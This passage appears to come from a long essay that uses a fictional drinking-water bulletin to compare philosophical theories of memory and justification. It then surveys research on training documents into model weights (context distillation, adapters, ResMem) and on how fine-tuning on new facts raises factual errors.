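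The formula assumes that *r* doesn't depend on whether the claim is true, but it easily could. If true claims appear in more documents than false ones, the model may reproduce them more often, and the formula will underestimate the model's reliability. It will overestimate reliability if popular errors spread further than their corrections.

The usual objection to reliabilism is that reliability nobody can detect doesn't seem to justify anything. Laurence BonJour imagined a clairvoyant who can reliably sense distant facts but has no reason to think she can. Her beliefs are nearly always true, but holding them seems no more reasonable than trusting a hunch. A user who sees only "40 units" and knows nothing about the model's record is in a similar position, however accurate the model is.

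### Support that the believer can find

Epistemic conservatives, who start from the believer's own point of view, hold that believing something gives a person a prima facie reason to keep believing it. In McGrath's example, you came to believe that Hannibal fought in the third Punic War because your six-year-old son said so, and you have since forgotten who told you. The belief is false and came from a poor source. McGrath still thinks you are rational to keep it, because if you gave it up, you would be dropping it while keeping other beliefs about the wars that look just the same to you.

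By this standard, Ana may in both May and September keep believing that the limit is 40, until she finds a reason to stop. The same would be true if she had got the figure from the guessing blogger. Critics object that this makes rationality too easy, since a belief formed on bad grounds would gain support as soon as someone held it. In response, McGrath adds that people lose their right to a belief if they could use ordinary thinking to put together a defeater from what they already have in mind. Someone who reasons that a roulette wheel is "due" for black could do this. The logician Gottlob Frege couldn't have been expected to find the contradiction in his axioms, because that took Bertrand Russell's brilliance.

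Under this condition, it matters whether Ana remembers the word "provisional". If she still remembers it in September, she can easily work out that the figure may be out of date. If she has forgotten it, she may keep her belief. McGrath concedes that a person could even gain support for a belief by taking a pill that erased the memories behind it, but replies that the person would lose other things, such as knowledge or reliability. Users want those things from a model. If a model has beliefs, conservatism may permit it to keep this one, but that permission gives a user no reason to adopt it.

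John Pollock defended another proposal, that seeming to remember something supports believing it, much as seeming to see something does. When Ana thinks about the limit, 40 comes back to her as something she once learned. The experience is the same in September as in May, so it gives her the same support. The main difficulty is that people aren't recalling most of their beliefs at any given moment. McGrath adds that even a remembered belief that does come to mind often brings no special feeling with it.

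Some defenders say that being disposed to recall something is enough to give a person a reason to believe it. Goldman replies with the example of a person who has forgotten a childhood phone number but would recognize it on hearing it. Before anyone mentions the number, the person has the disposition but doesn't seem to have a reason to believe that the number is the right one.

Nobody has established that language models have anything like the experience of remembering. If a model writes "I recall that the limit is 40", the words "I recall" may be only part of the text it has learned to produce. Researchers can measure the probability that a model assigns to its answer, but before treating it as a sign of the answer's support, they would need to show that the two rise and fall together. Without such a sign, the proposal does not support "40 units" either before or after June.

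Besides an experience, access internalists require that the person be able to tell, by reflection, that memory justifies the belief. Ana meets this requirement in both months if she can say that the figure feels familiar and that she normally gets such figures from official documents. If "40" simply popped into her head, her belief would be no better justified than the clairvoyant's. The view explains why the clairvoyant's beliefs seem unreasonable, but it looks too demanding for young children, who seem to hold many reasonable beliefs from memory before they can think about their own memories.

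This is the strictest verdict on the model. A bare "40 units" gives the user nothing to reflect on, so it fails both in May, when it is true, and in September. Test results could supply the missing reason, but that reason wouldn't come from anything the model kept from the bulletin.

Under these theories, the agency's notice alone does not make Ana's belief unjustified. The notice affects her justification only if she learns of it, or if a reliabilist counts aging sources as part of the process. How well a correction works therefore depends heavily on whether someone who has forgotten the source can recognize that the correction applies to their belief.

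### Frise's dilemmas

Frise argues that preservationists have no good account of what happens to a belief's justification when its forgotten source is discredited. In one example, Brown learned a fact years ago from a textbook called *United States History*. She still believes it but has forgotten where she read it. Today she discovers that the book is mostly false. The question is whether she loses her justification for believing the fact.

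Suppose Brown does lose her justification when she makes the discovery. A twin who learned the same fact from a different book, *American History*, and makes the same discovery today keeps hers. Yet the two women have the same evidence, and neither can see any link between the discovery and the fact. Brown would lose her justification without any sign of the loss. Because people remember their sources poorly, this would happen often.

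The alternative is that Brown's old belief stays justified, even though anyone who took the same fact from the same book today would be unjustified in believing it. Frise calls this "grandfathering". It would also mean that Brown's ignorance keeps her belief justified, which is what many preservationists found unacceptable about forgotten defeat.

The June notice is an easier case because it gives a new limit. If Ana reads that the limit is 25, she can correct her belief without remembering where she got 40. But if the agency had only withdrawn the March bulletin because of a faulty instrument, without mentioning the contaminant or a new limit, Ana could have read the withdrawal and not realized that it affected any of her beliefs. McGrath describes a similar case, in which you learn that a family friend is unreliable but have forgotten that this friend told you about Florence Nightingale's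 reforms. McGrath holds that you needn't give up what you believe about Nightingale.

Forgetting a source therefore leaves people open to rebutting defeaters, which contradict the claim, but shields them from many undercutting defeaters, which discredit its support. The same would be true of a model that had kept the number 40 but lost its connection to the bulletin. A user who had read the withdrawal would still have no reason to distrust the answer. But a developer who kept records of the training documents could connect the answer to the withdrawn bulletin, and Brown has no such records. It is therefore less strange to say that discrediting the source removes the warrant in the model's case than in Brown's, because someone is in a position to find out.

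Frise's other dilemmas concern whether the past matters to justification. Smith formed a justified belief weeks ago and has forgotten the evidence. An exact mental duplicate of Smith comes into existence today, with the same beliefs but no past. If only Smith's belief is justified, two people with identical minds differ in justification, though the duplicate has made no mistake. If both beliefs are justified, preservationism can't explain the duplicate's, because it had no earlier justification to preserve. Some other theory has to explain it, and Frise suspects that theory would also explain Smith's.

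Developers could in principle make duplicate models, though nobody can make duplicate people. Suppose the agency and the guessing blogger publish the same sentence. If one copy of a model is trained on the agency's sentence and another on the blogger's, with everything else equal, the two copies end up with identical weights. On a historical theory, a belief's past affects its present justification, so one model's answer could be warranted and the other's not. On a time-slice theory, this is impossible because only present facts matter. The historical theory seems right about where the answers came from, but a user who has only a model and its output can't use it to tell whether an answer is warranted.

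In Frise's last case, someone asks Black about something he justifiedly believes, and he can't recall it. One counterpart of Black recalls the answer vividly and another only dimly, and the dim recollection seems to give less justification. If Black's failure doesn't reduce his justification, he remains as well justified as the counterpart with the vivid memory, and so better justified than the one who recalled the answer dimly. If the failure does reduce his justification, the best explanation Frise finds is that justification requires a disposition to recall. But Earl Conee and Feldman already use that disposition to explain why remembered beliefs are justified, without appealing to the past.

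Preservationists could accept that their theory is one part of a larger one, which would make the objections from the cases of Smith and Black much weaker. The case of Brown is harder for them to accommodate, since both answers seem wrong. Frise concludes that having once had good evidence may not be what justifies people now in believing what they remember, but doesn't conclude that they lack justification. This weakens the simplest argument for trained models, that the model's answer must still be good because the bulletin was a good source.

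### Where the comparison with a model strains

All these theories are about believers, and a model may have no beliefs. If it has none, conservatism doesn't apply to it, and preservationism doesn't strictly apply. Even if a model does have beliefs, preservationists require that a belief was justified when it was formed. Ana had reasons to trust a health agency when she read its bulletin, but we would need evidence that training involves anything like judging who wrote a document. Reliabilism is the easiest to adapt, since a process can be accurate whether or not anyone involved believes anything.

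The user's belief is a clearer subject, but the user hasn't forgotten any evidence. Ana once had the bulletin in front of her, while the September user never saw it. Some philosophers would give this difference less weight because they think of memory as testimony from one's earlier self, like an old diary. On that view, Ana and the user would both rely on a record whose grounds they can't see. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection to the diary view. A person may remember two beliefs but not the reasons for either, even though one originally had much better support. The diary view makes the two beliefs equally justified, though the person has neither learned nor forgotten anything that would make them equal.

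A trained model may also rebuild a claim instead of storing it, since it produces "40 units" afresh each time from weights that many other documents also shaped. Human memory is similar. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, it keeps some information, expands on it, mixes it with background knowledge and adds details from the moment of recall. Philosophers from Plato onward compared memory to a wax tablet or a storehouse, but psychologists largely gave up the storehouse picture during the twentieth century.

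Constructive memory makes people more like models, but that doesn't straightforwardly support the claim that either preserves warrant. If people recall something different from what they stored, there may be no single belief for memory to preserve, and preservationism would apply to much less than its supporters hoped. Kourken Michaelian argues, more optimistically, that memory can be reliable while generating new content, and that a reliabilist can count the results as justified. A model's rebuilt answers could be justified in the same way, but someone would have to show that they are accurate.

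Reconstruction can also introduce errors from outside sources. Psychologists have found that people who hear a misleading account of an event they witnessed may later "remember" the false details, and a model could mix its sources in a similar way. Losing detail is sometimes harmless or even useful. Bernecker and Thomas Grundmann point out that memory can simplify a belief and so make it more likely to be true. Someone who remembers "40.2 units" as "about 40" is more likely to be right, but someone who forgets the "provisionally" in a claim is more likely to be wrong.

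## How much of a document survives when it is trained into the weights

Researchers measure how much of a document survives training by training a model on it and then asking the model questions without the document in its input. Most of these tests measure whether the content survives, and provide little evidence about whether the model retains how well established that content is or where it came from. The results depend heavily on which questions the developers used during training.

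### How context distillation works

Context distillation uses one model in two roles. The teacher has the document in its input, and the student doesn't. With the invented water bulletin, the procedure would go like this:

1. A model writes questions about the bulletin, such as "What is the limit for the contaminant?"
2. The teacher reads the bulletin and a question, then writes an answer. At each word of the answer, the developer records the probabilities the teacher gives to possible next words.
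3. The student receives the question without the bulletin and computes its own probabilities at the same points in the same answer.
4. The training program measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are and adjusts the student's weights to bring them closer.

The program repeats the last two steps over many questions. With slightly simplified symbols, Charakorn and colleagues define the quantity to minimize as

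loss = average over (*x*, *y*) of KL( *P*(*y* | *x*, *c*) ‖ *Q*(*y* | *x*) )

Here *c* is the document, *x* is a question about it and *y* is the teacher's answer. *P*(*y* | *x*, *c*) is the probability that the original model gives to the answer when it has both the question and the document. *Q*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the student gives to the same answer with only the question. The student starts as a copy of the original model, and training changes only the student. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence. At one point in the answer it is

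KL(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*v*) log( *P*(*v*) / *Q*(*v*) )

where the sum runs over every possible next word *v*. The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities match, and it is large when the student gives little probability to a word that the teacher makes likely. Suppose the teacher gives "40" a probability of 0.9 and the student gives it 0.2. If we treat all other words as one alternative, the divergence is about 1.15. Once training has raised the student's probability to 0.85, it is about 0.01.

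The document affects the loss only through the teacher's answers. If the agency's bulletin and the blogger's guess led the teacher to the same probabilities on every training question, they would train the student in the same way. The formula has no term for the source's issuer, date or reliability. The student can still learn these details if the training questions lead the teacher to state them. A teacher that answers "provisionally 40 units, according to the agency's March bulletin" gives the student all of those words to imitate. But if the questions are only about the number, a student can reach a loss of zero without learning anything about where the number came from.

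The student also copies the teacher's misreadings, because it is trained to match the teacher's answer, not the text of the bulletin. But matching the teacher's probabilities passes on some of the teacher's uncertainty, which training on the answer's words alone would discard. This may be why matching probabilities also works better. Halfway through training, Charakorn and colleagues' method reached 82% of the score of a model reading the passage when it matched probabilities, and 76% when it learned only to predict the words.

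### From one document to ninety-nine

Ordinary context distillation needs a new training run for every document. Charakorn and colleagues avoid this by training a second network, a hypernetwork, to produce an adapter from a document in one pass. They trained it on about 3.2 million passages, using the same loss as ordinary distillation. It can convert a new document in under a second, while distilling one short passage with generated questions took more than 100 seconds.

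On SQuAD, a test of questions about short passages, a small Gemma model with these adapters reached 82.5% of the score it got when it could read the passage. The score measures how much the wording of an answer overlaps with a reference answer. On three tests with longer documents, the adapters kept about 86% of the reading score on one and about half on the other two.

On short passages, most of the loss seems to come from what the training questions fail to cover, not from the adapter's size. When Charakorn and colleagues used ordinary distillation on the same question they would later ask, the model reached 98.8% of its reading score on 100 SQuAD examples, so an adapter can evidently hold the answer to almost any one question about a short passage. With 20 generated questions about the passage instead, the model reached 50.6%, and with 100 it reached 65.0%.

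The number of documents matters too. Figuerola Hurtado, whose adapter outscored a keyword retriever on 15 documents, tried collections of up to 99. Accuracy was between 86% and 98% with a single document. With an adapter of fixed size, it fell from 71% on 25 documents to 50% on 50. Doubling the adapter's rank, which controls how many weights it has, raised accuracy on the 50 documents to 64%. The best result with 99 documents was 68.4%, which Figuerola Hurtado reached by enlarging the adapter again, slowing its training and shortening the answers for the older documents.

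For each claim, Figuerola Hurtado wrote eight training questions and two differently worded test questions. A high score therefore shows that the model can recall a claim when the question is reworded, but not that it learned facts which no training question mentioned. The 28-point gain from better training data is also hard to interpret, because removing trivia from the claims probably made both the training and the test easier. Separating better learning from easier questions would take a fixed set of test questions. Lenient scoring doesn't explain the advantage of short answers, which grew when Figuerola Hurtado rescored the answers under stricter rules.

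Each claim in the training data came with a word-for-word quotation from its source. But the question-answering stage rewarded only the words of the answer, so it did not train the model to link a claim to its quotation. The developer could still look up the quotation in the training data.

Kou and colleagues tried to cover more of each document. Training on questions and answers teaches only the facts that someone chose to ask about, so their method, Inject, Align, Recover, begins with the documents themselves. In the first stage, the model learns to continue a document from its opening, to rebuild it from a summary or outline, or to write it out in response to a general instruction. The second stage trains the model to answer questions. The third merges its weights with those of the original model, because the first two stages damage its general abilities. The simplest merge is

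merged weights = original weights + λ × (trained weights − original weights)

where λ is a number between 0 and 1. A smaller λ recovers more of the original model but keeps less of what it learned from the documents.

Across eight combinations of model and document collection, the method beat ordinary question-and-answer training by an average of 3.6 percentage points on questions about the documents and 12.1 points on general ability. But general ability was still usually below the original model's. On one of the two collections, Qwen3-4B answered 34.3% of the test questions at least partly correctly before training, 42.4% after ordinary training and 50.5% after all three stages. A 32-billion-parameter model reached 63.9% before merging and 62.8% afterward, so even the best of these models missed more than a third of the questions.

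Documents that contradict what a model already learned are a harder test and more closely resemble the June notice. Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, trained models on 5,000 invented news passages describing changes in the world, then tested them with multiple-choice questions whose wrong options included outdated facts. Their version of distillation needs no generated questions. It picks a sentence from a passage, gives the teacher all the text before it, and trains the student, which doesn't see that text, to match the teacher's probabilities for the sentence.

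Distillation raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 15.5% to 44.2% and Llama 3.1 8B's from 20.1% to 44.9%. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 36.3% and 33.9% when Padmanabhan and colleagues limited its damage to other skills in the same way. Distillation preserved more of the updates, but both models still got more than half the questions wrong.

The choice of sentences also affects what the student learns about a document's provenance. The student never has to match the opening sentence of a passage, which serves only as background for the teacher. If a bulletin gives its issuer and date only in its first sentence, the student can learn them only from their effect on the teacher's probabilities for later sentences.

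### ResMem and its retrieval baseline

*From Lookups to Lessons* (Han, He and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to all of English Wikipedia. Its method, ResMem, leaves the language model Mistral 7B unchanged and trains a separate memory of about 1.5 billion parameters to correct its predictions. Before training, a keyword search finds passages related to each stretch of Wikipedia text. Mistral reads those passages and then the text, and ResMem saves Mistral's 64 most likely next words at every point, with their probabilities. During training, Mistral reads the text without the passages. The memory takes Mistral's internal state at each point and learns a correction that moves the prediction toward the saved probabilities and the actual next word.

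When someone asks a question, the system searches for nothing. It computes

probabilities = softmax(*z* + γ*s*)

where *z* holds Mistral's own scores for the possible next words, *s* holds the memory's corrections and γ sets their strength. The softmax function turns scores into probabilities that add up to 1. At γ = 0 the memory has no effect. If the memory had learned its targets perfectly, *s* would be the difference between the prediction Mistral should make and the one it makes unaided.

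Han and colleagues work out when such a correction changes the answer. Let *m*₁ be the logarithm of the odds Mistral gives its own word over another, and *m*₂ the logarithm of the odds the training target gives that other word over Mistral's. The other word replaces Mistral's only if γ*m*₂ is greater than (1 − γ)*m*₁. If Mistral gives a wrong figure odds of 3 to 1 over the right one, then at γ = 0.3, the setting Han and colleagues used to count corrected and broken answers, the target has to give the right figure odds of more than about 13 to 1. This threshold protects many of Mistral's correct answers, but it protects confident mistakes equally well. A good source has an advantage only if reading it makes the teacher more confident.

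Han and colleagues tested the system on 38,627 questions from five datasets. They scored the answers with F1, which combines precision (the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference answer) and recall (the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the answer). One baseline fetched five Wikipedia passages by keyword search and put them in Mistral's input.

| Dataset | Mistral alone | With retrieval | With ResMem |
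|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 24.52 | 21.89 | 25.69 |
| WebQuestions | 30.77 | 16.76 | 31.94 |
| TriviaQA | 60.24 | 56.95 | 61.57 |
| PopQA | 25.15 | 25.86 | 26.91 |
| HotpotQA | 23.47 | 26.27 | 26.29 |
| Mean F1 | 32.83 | 29.55 | 34.48 |

ResMem raised the mean by 1.65 points, while retrieval lowered it by 3.28. But the retrieval baseline could write up to 64 tokens and the other systems only 12, and F1 penalizes extra words. On the first three datasets, retrieval made the reference answers more probable on average, even though the answers Mistral wrote scored worse. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages, retrieval and ResMem were nearly tied.

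The small average gain is also the net result of changes in both directions. ResMem corrected 704 of Mistral's wrong answers but made 381 of its right answers wrong. Given Mistral's scores on the five datasets, that is roughly 2.6% of its wrong answers and 3.3% of its right ones. Someone who asks one of those 381 questions gets a false answer where Mistral alone would have been right, and nothing in the answer shows that the memory caused the error. An earlier type of trained memory did worse, correcting 633 answers and making 482 wrong.

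### Why the comparisons with retrieval disagree

The choice of metric can decide which method wins. In *Encode Once, Answer Many*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2026) built another network that turns a document into an adapter in one pass. They compared Qwen3-4B using the adapter with the same model reading the document. When they told the models to output only the answer, reading won on all six datasets, with an F1 of 71.1 against 46.3 on SQuAD. Without that instruction, the adapter had the higher F1 on SQuAD, 24.5 against 22.6, but the reading model's answers still contained more of the reference words, with a recall of 93.9% against 86.6%. Both models wrote long answers, so F1 mostly reflected how many extra words they wrote. Zhong and colleagues therefore do not treat the adapter's lead as evidence that it matches reading.

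Including provenance can even lower an answer's F1 score. If the reference answer is "40 units", that exact answer scores 1. The answer "Provisionally 40 units, according to March's agency bulletin" has a recall of 1 but a precision of only 2/8, so its F1 is 0.4. Developers who choose between methods by F1 will tend to favor the one that leaves out the details a careful reader needs.

Parametric retrieval searches for relevant documents, as ordinary retrieval does, but loads an adapter trained on each document instead of adding the text to the model's input. Earlier studies reported higher F1 scores for this method than for ordinary retrieval. *Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Tang, Ni and colleagues, 2025) instead used a language model to judge whether each response contained the right answer. The model agreed with human judges on 96.7% of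 300 examples. By this measure, the adapters no longer consistently outperformed ordinary retrieval, and they were much weaker at combining facts from several passages. Using the adapters and the text together gave the best results.

Storing content in weights doesn't have to erase all provenance. Parametric retrieval picks an adapter for each document, so its operator could record which documents it used for a given answer. A user could then open those documents, although the adapters wouldn't show which sentence affected the answer. ResMem mixes all of Wikipedia into one memory, so there is no comparable list to record.

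How training compares with retrieval also depends on the quality of the search. Han and colleagues and Figuerola Hurtado both compared their methods with keyword search, which can miss a passage that uses different words from the question. Charakorn and colleagues and Zhong and colleagues gave the reading model the right document, so their results show how training compares with retrieval when the search succeeds. In Figuerola Hurtado's test, the adapter also beat a model that received the right passage, so search errors can't explain its whole advantage. The scoring in that test favored short answers, and the adapter had been trained on differently worded questions about the same claims.

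The tasks also differ. Adapters do best on questions with one short answer. On DROP, which often requires counting or arithmetic, Zhong and colleagues' adapter scored 14.3, compared with 37.1 for reading the text. On HotpotQA, the scores were 28.7 and 65.2. Han and colleagues' questions leave less room for either method to improve scores, because Mistral had probably seen much of Wikipedia in its original training.

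These results are reasonably consistent. Training can match or beat retrieval when developers know roughly what people will ask, the answers are short and the search is poor. When the model has the right document and the scoring is fair to longer answers, reading the document usually preserves more of it than training does, especially if the answer depends on several facts. A health agency's bulletin is short and easy to identify, so a developer would need a strong practical reason to rely on training alone.

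### Giving the document back

If a user pastes the March bulletin into a conversation with a model that has already learned it and asks the model to check its answer, the bulletin might make the model less accurate. In *When Context Returns*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) distilled instructions and hints into models and then put the same text back into their input. Accuracy fell noticeably in 8 of 14 combinations of model and task.

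The clearest case was a small Llama model answering multiple-choice medical questions. Before training, it got 60.0% right without a helpful system prompt and 73.2% with it. After training, it got 74.8% right without the prompt, so it had apparently learned what the prompt provided. But when Wang and colleagues restored the prompt, accuracy dropped to 65.3%, and the model missed 15.7% of the questions it had previously answered correctly.

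The distillation formula allows this because it compares the teacher only with a student that doesn't have the context. Training changes the weights the student uses with or without the context, but the formula doesn't constrain what the student does when the context is provided again.

Wang and colleagues' highest figure for overturned results, 41.2%, needs more caution. It comes from a navigation game in which the models' moves involved chance, so a model could win once and lose the next time on the same input. With the hints restored, the model lost 47.4% of all its games, so a similar share of wins would have been overturned even if the two sets of games were unrelated. The fall in its win rate from 63.8% to 52.6% is better evidence that the hints did harm. The medical test involved no random choice of words, so chance doesn't explain the overturned results there.

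None of this directly shows what happens with a factual document. The main experiments used system prompts, game hints and general advice on solving mathematics problems, and Wang and colleagues trained each model only once. Advice such as "plan your moves first" changes how a model works through a task, while a bulletin supplies a fact that the model can copy. The evidence from documents is more encouraging. In two of Charakorn and colleagues' tests, using the adapter with the long document in the prompt worked slightly better than using the document alone, and Tang and colleagues got their best results from combining adapters with text. But these results are averages, so some answers could have become worse.

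A user can check a learned claim by reading the bulletin or giving it to a model that hasn't trained on it. Asking the trained model to compare its answer with the text is a weaker check, because the weights that may have produced the mistake also affect how the model reads the text. This is why Reynolds requires a check to be independent of the error.

Wang and colleagues propose a remedy that could make checking harder. It adds a loss term that penalizes the model for answering differently when the context it has learned is put back in the prompt. In the medical test, this cut the share of overturned answers from 15.7% to 1.6% and raised accuracy with the prompt to 75.3%. But someone who pastes in a bulletin to check a figure wants the answer to change if the figure is wrong. If a model had learned 45 from a misreading, this remedy would train it to keep answering 45 even with the correct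 bulletin in the prompt. The remedy suits a prompt the model has learned correctly, but developers would need another test before using it for facts that may change.

### What accuracy shows about warrant

Answer accuracy bears most directly on the reliabilist's question of how often the process gives true answers. But the reference answers in these tests usually come from the documents themselves, so scoring against them treats the source as correct, equivalent to setting *a* to 1 in the earlier reliability calculation. If the bulletin contained a misprint, a model that repeated it would be marked correct.

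A correct answer also doesn't show that the model got it from the document. On the second of Kou and colleagues' collections, Qwen3-4B answered 70.6% of the questions at least partly correctly before training and 76.3% afterward, so most of its success didn't depend on the training documents. Zhong and colleagues' model scored 35.6 on one dataset without seeing the passages, 49.4 with an adapter, and 57.1 when reading them. Padmanabhan and colleagues' test is more informative because it uses invented news, which a model is unlikely to know beforehand. An improvement there is good evidence that the answers depend on the training passages, which is one condition for inheriting their support.

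Even when a test score gives a user the kind of reason an internalist asks for, it supports every answer equally, including the wrong ones. The user can't tell from the score whether "40 units" has lost the word "provisionally", or which document to check. The score may also stop applying when the developer adds more documents. Figuerola Hurtado's adapter fell from 71% to 50% when the collection doubled, so a user relying on the earlier score would have expected too few errors.

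## Fine-tuning experiments on new facts and hallucination

Training a model on one document can change its answers about things the document never mentions. All of a model's facts share the same weights, so an adjustment that makes "40 units" more likely could also change the model's answer when asked for the capital of Belize. Several researchers, including OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, also suspected that repeatedly training a model to answer questions whose answers it never learned might teach it to answer even when it doesn't know.

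### Sorting facts by what the model can already answer

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues ran the founding experiment on this question in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model that newer ones have replaced. Their questions came from EntityQuestions, a dataset of short questions and answers, such as "Where is Paris located?" and "France", built from the public database Wikidata.

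The researchers first tested which questions the model could already answer. They put each question into ten prompts, each with a different set of four worked examples. For each prompt, they recorded one answer generated by always choosing the most probable next word and 16 generated with some randomness. They then used the 170 answers to each question to place it in one of four categories.

| Category | Before fine-tuning | Example | Share of questions |
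|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | The top answer is correct with every prompt | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| Maybe known | The top answer is correct with some prompts | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| Weakly known | The top answer is never correct, but some random ones are | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (journalist) | 17% |
| Unknown | No answer is correct | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

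"Known" here means only that the model produces the right answer. Scoring required an exact match with the reference answer, so a known fact could be counted as unknown if the model worded the answer differently. Gekhman and colleagues checked 100 answers that had failed to match and found that 90 were wrong.

They then built training sets of 6,142 questions and varied the share of unknown ones from none to all. They fine-tuned the model on each set for 50 epochs, or passes through the data, and tested it on other questions that shared no people, places or answers with the training set. The model could answer these only from its original training, so a fine-tuned model that did worse than another was failing on facts it had once been able to give. Gekhman and colleagues call such a failure a hallucination, which is narrower than the usual sense of a fluent false answer. Their term covers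 both facts that fine-tuning has erased from the weights and facts that are still there but that the model no longer produces.

### Errors rise as the model learns the unknown facts

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Its test accuracy peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, when it had fitted most of the known examples (it gave the training answer when asked) but few of the unknown ones. As it went on to fit the unknown examples, its test accuracy fell. Gekhman and colleagues summarized the pattern with a fitted line:

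accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (share of known examples fitted) − 8.3 × (share of unknown examples fitted)

Accuracy is in percent, and both shares are fractions of the whole training set. The line accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.86). Suppose half of the training examples are known and half unknown. When the model has fitted only the known half, the line gives an accuracy of 36.9 + 7.3 × 0.5, or about 40.6%. Fitting the unknown half as well lowers this by 8.3 × 0.5 points, to about 36.4%, which is slightly below the 36.9% the line gives for a model that has fitted nothing. These figures are low because the test includes many questions that the model could never answer.

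The line alone doesn't establish that unknown facts cause the errors, since a model that has fitted more of these facts has usually also trained for longer. But when Gekhman and colleagues removed the unknown examples and trained for just as long, accuracy barely fell. When they trained only on unknown examples, accuracy on highly known test questions dropped from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% after 50 epochs.

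Fine-tuning on new facts, such as the locations of obscure places, also lowered accuracy on kinds of question that were missing from the training set. Accuracy fell by up to 6 points on seven such kinds, including "Who founded X?", compared with up to 14 points on the kinds the model had trained on.

Gekhman and colleagues tried three remedies. Early stopping ends training when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaks, and filtering removes the unknown examples beforehand. Both avoid most of the harm by keeping the model from learning the new facts, so neither helps a developer who wants to train a bulletin into the weights. The third remedy replaced the answers to unknown training questions with "I don't know". The model then answered only 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Over the whole test, its correct answers fell from 43% to about 36%, and its wrong answers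 from 57% to about 22%. That could be better for users, but this model hasn't learned the new facts either.

Filtering doesn't fully protect what a model already knows. In *Gradual Learning*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) sorted facts into the same four categories for two newer models and trained each model only on the facts it maybe knew. About 21% of Qwen2-7B's highly known facts and 14% of LLaMA3-8B's dropped to a lower category. Some of this is noise, because repeating the test can change a fact's category, but Li and colleagues checked for this and attribute much of the change to the training.

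### Experiments with invented people

With real facts, researchers can only estimate what a model has already learned. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training a small model from scratch on biographies of invented people. Each biography gave six details, such as a birthplace, a university and an employer. The model first learned how common each detail was overall. Its performance then plateaued before it began to learn about individuals.

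A well-calibrated model should fall back on overall frequencies for a person it has never read about. If 2% of the people in its training data were born in Shanghai, it should give Shanghai a probability of 2%. But as soon as Zucchet and colleagues' model began to learn about individuals, it also began to make confident, wrong predictions about people who weren't in its training data. It was less confident about them than about the people it had trained on, so its probabilities still gave some warning, but a user who sees only the answer doesn't get that warning. Similarly, a model that has learned limits for twenty contaminants might give a precise figure for one that no bulletin covers.

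Zucchet and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on new people. Within a few hundred steps, it had lost much of what it had learned about the old ones and had learned very little about the new ones. Mixing old biographies into the training data helped the model recover later but didn't prevent the early loss. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, the harm came late, as the model fitted the unknown facts. The difference may come from the models, since Zucchet and colleagues' was tiny and trained only on biographies. Still, a developer can't assume that a short training run is harmless.

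Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, examined which new facts do the most harm. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a major. They taught the model Qwen2.5-1.5B about 2,000 of these people, half of whom they reserved for testing, and left the other 1,000 unknown to it. In the next stage of training, they used only new people in the examples for one attribute, such as the major, and only familiar people for the other three. Accuracy on the test people's majors, which the model had already learned, fell by more than half. Accuracy on the other attributes and on real facts from Wikidata fell less.

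Dang and colleagues then varied how much of the one attribute was new. When the training set still included some familiar people's majors, accuracy fell slowly until new ones dominated. When it included no familiar majors, even a few new ones severely reduced accuracy. The overall proportion of new facts therefore mattered less than whether one kind of fact was entirely new. A developer who trains a model only on this year's drinking-water limits would be in the second situation, and could reduce the damage by adding some limits that the model already gives correctly.

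The order of training also affects accuracy. Dang and colleagues trained the model on new facts and then on a final batch of familiar ones, which made up 20% of the data. Its accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on familiar facts, and was lower when the same examples were shuffled. Accuracy recovered even for kinds of fact that the final batch left out, so the batch did more than reteach what the model had lost.

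Dang and colleagues trace the errors to attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier words as it writes. After learning new facts, the model gave less weight to the person's name in the question, and larger drops tended to go with more errors. But when Dang and colleagues added a penalty for changes in attention, the model made fewer errors on the Wikidata questions even though its attention to the names there fell further. Zucchet and colleagues found that attention patterns were stable in their model, and reproduced the main effects in a toy network without attention. Weaker attention to names may contribute to the errors, but it probably isn't the whole cause.

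### Kaplan's experiment and self-distillation

In April 2026, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues repeated the 2024 experiment on current open-weight models in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, and tried to separate learning new facts from losing old ones. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 highly known facts and 8,000 unknown ones, then tested it on highly known facts held out of the training data. Accuracy on the held-out facts reached 93% in the first epoch or two, while the model was learning the question-and-answer format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown facts. Accuracy didn't fall when they trained the model without the unknown facts.

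Their remedy is self-distillation. They first train the model on known facts for one epoch, so that it learns the format, and then freeze a copy to serve as the teacher. The student goes on to train on all the facts with the loss

loss = task loss + λ × KL( *P*(teacher) ‖ *P*(student) )

The task loss is the ordinary penalty for failing to predict the training answer. The second term is the average divergence between the teacher's and student's next-word probabilities, up to a scaling factor, and λ sets its weight. The teacher only keeps the student close to its earlier predictions, while the task loss trains the student on the new facts. Unlike the teacher in context distillation, this teacher has no document and hasn't learned the new facts. A larger λ protects old facts better but slows the learning of new ones.

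| Training method | New facts correct | Held-out known facts correct |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, known facts only | not applicable | 95.8% |
| Standard, known and new facts | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Adapter (best of two sizes) | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Updating attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |

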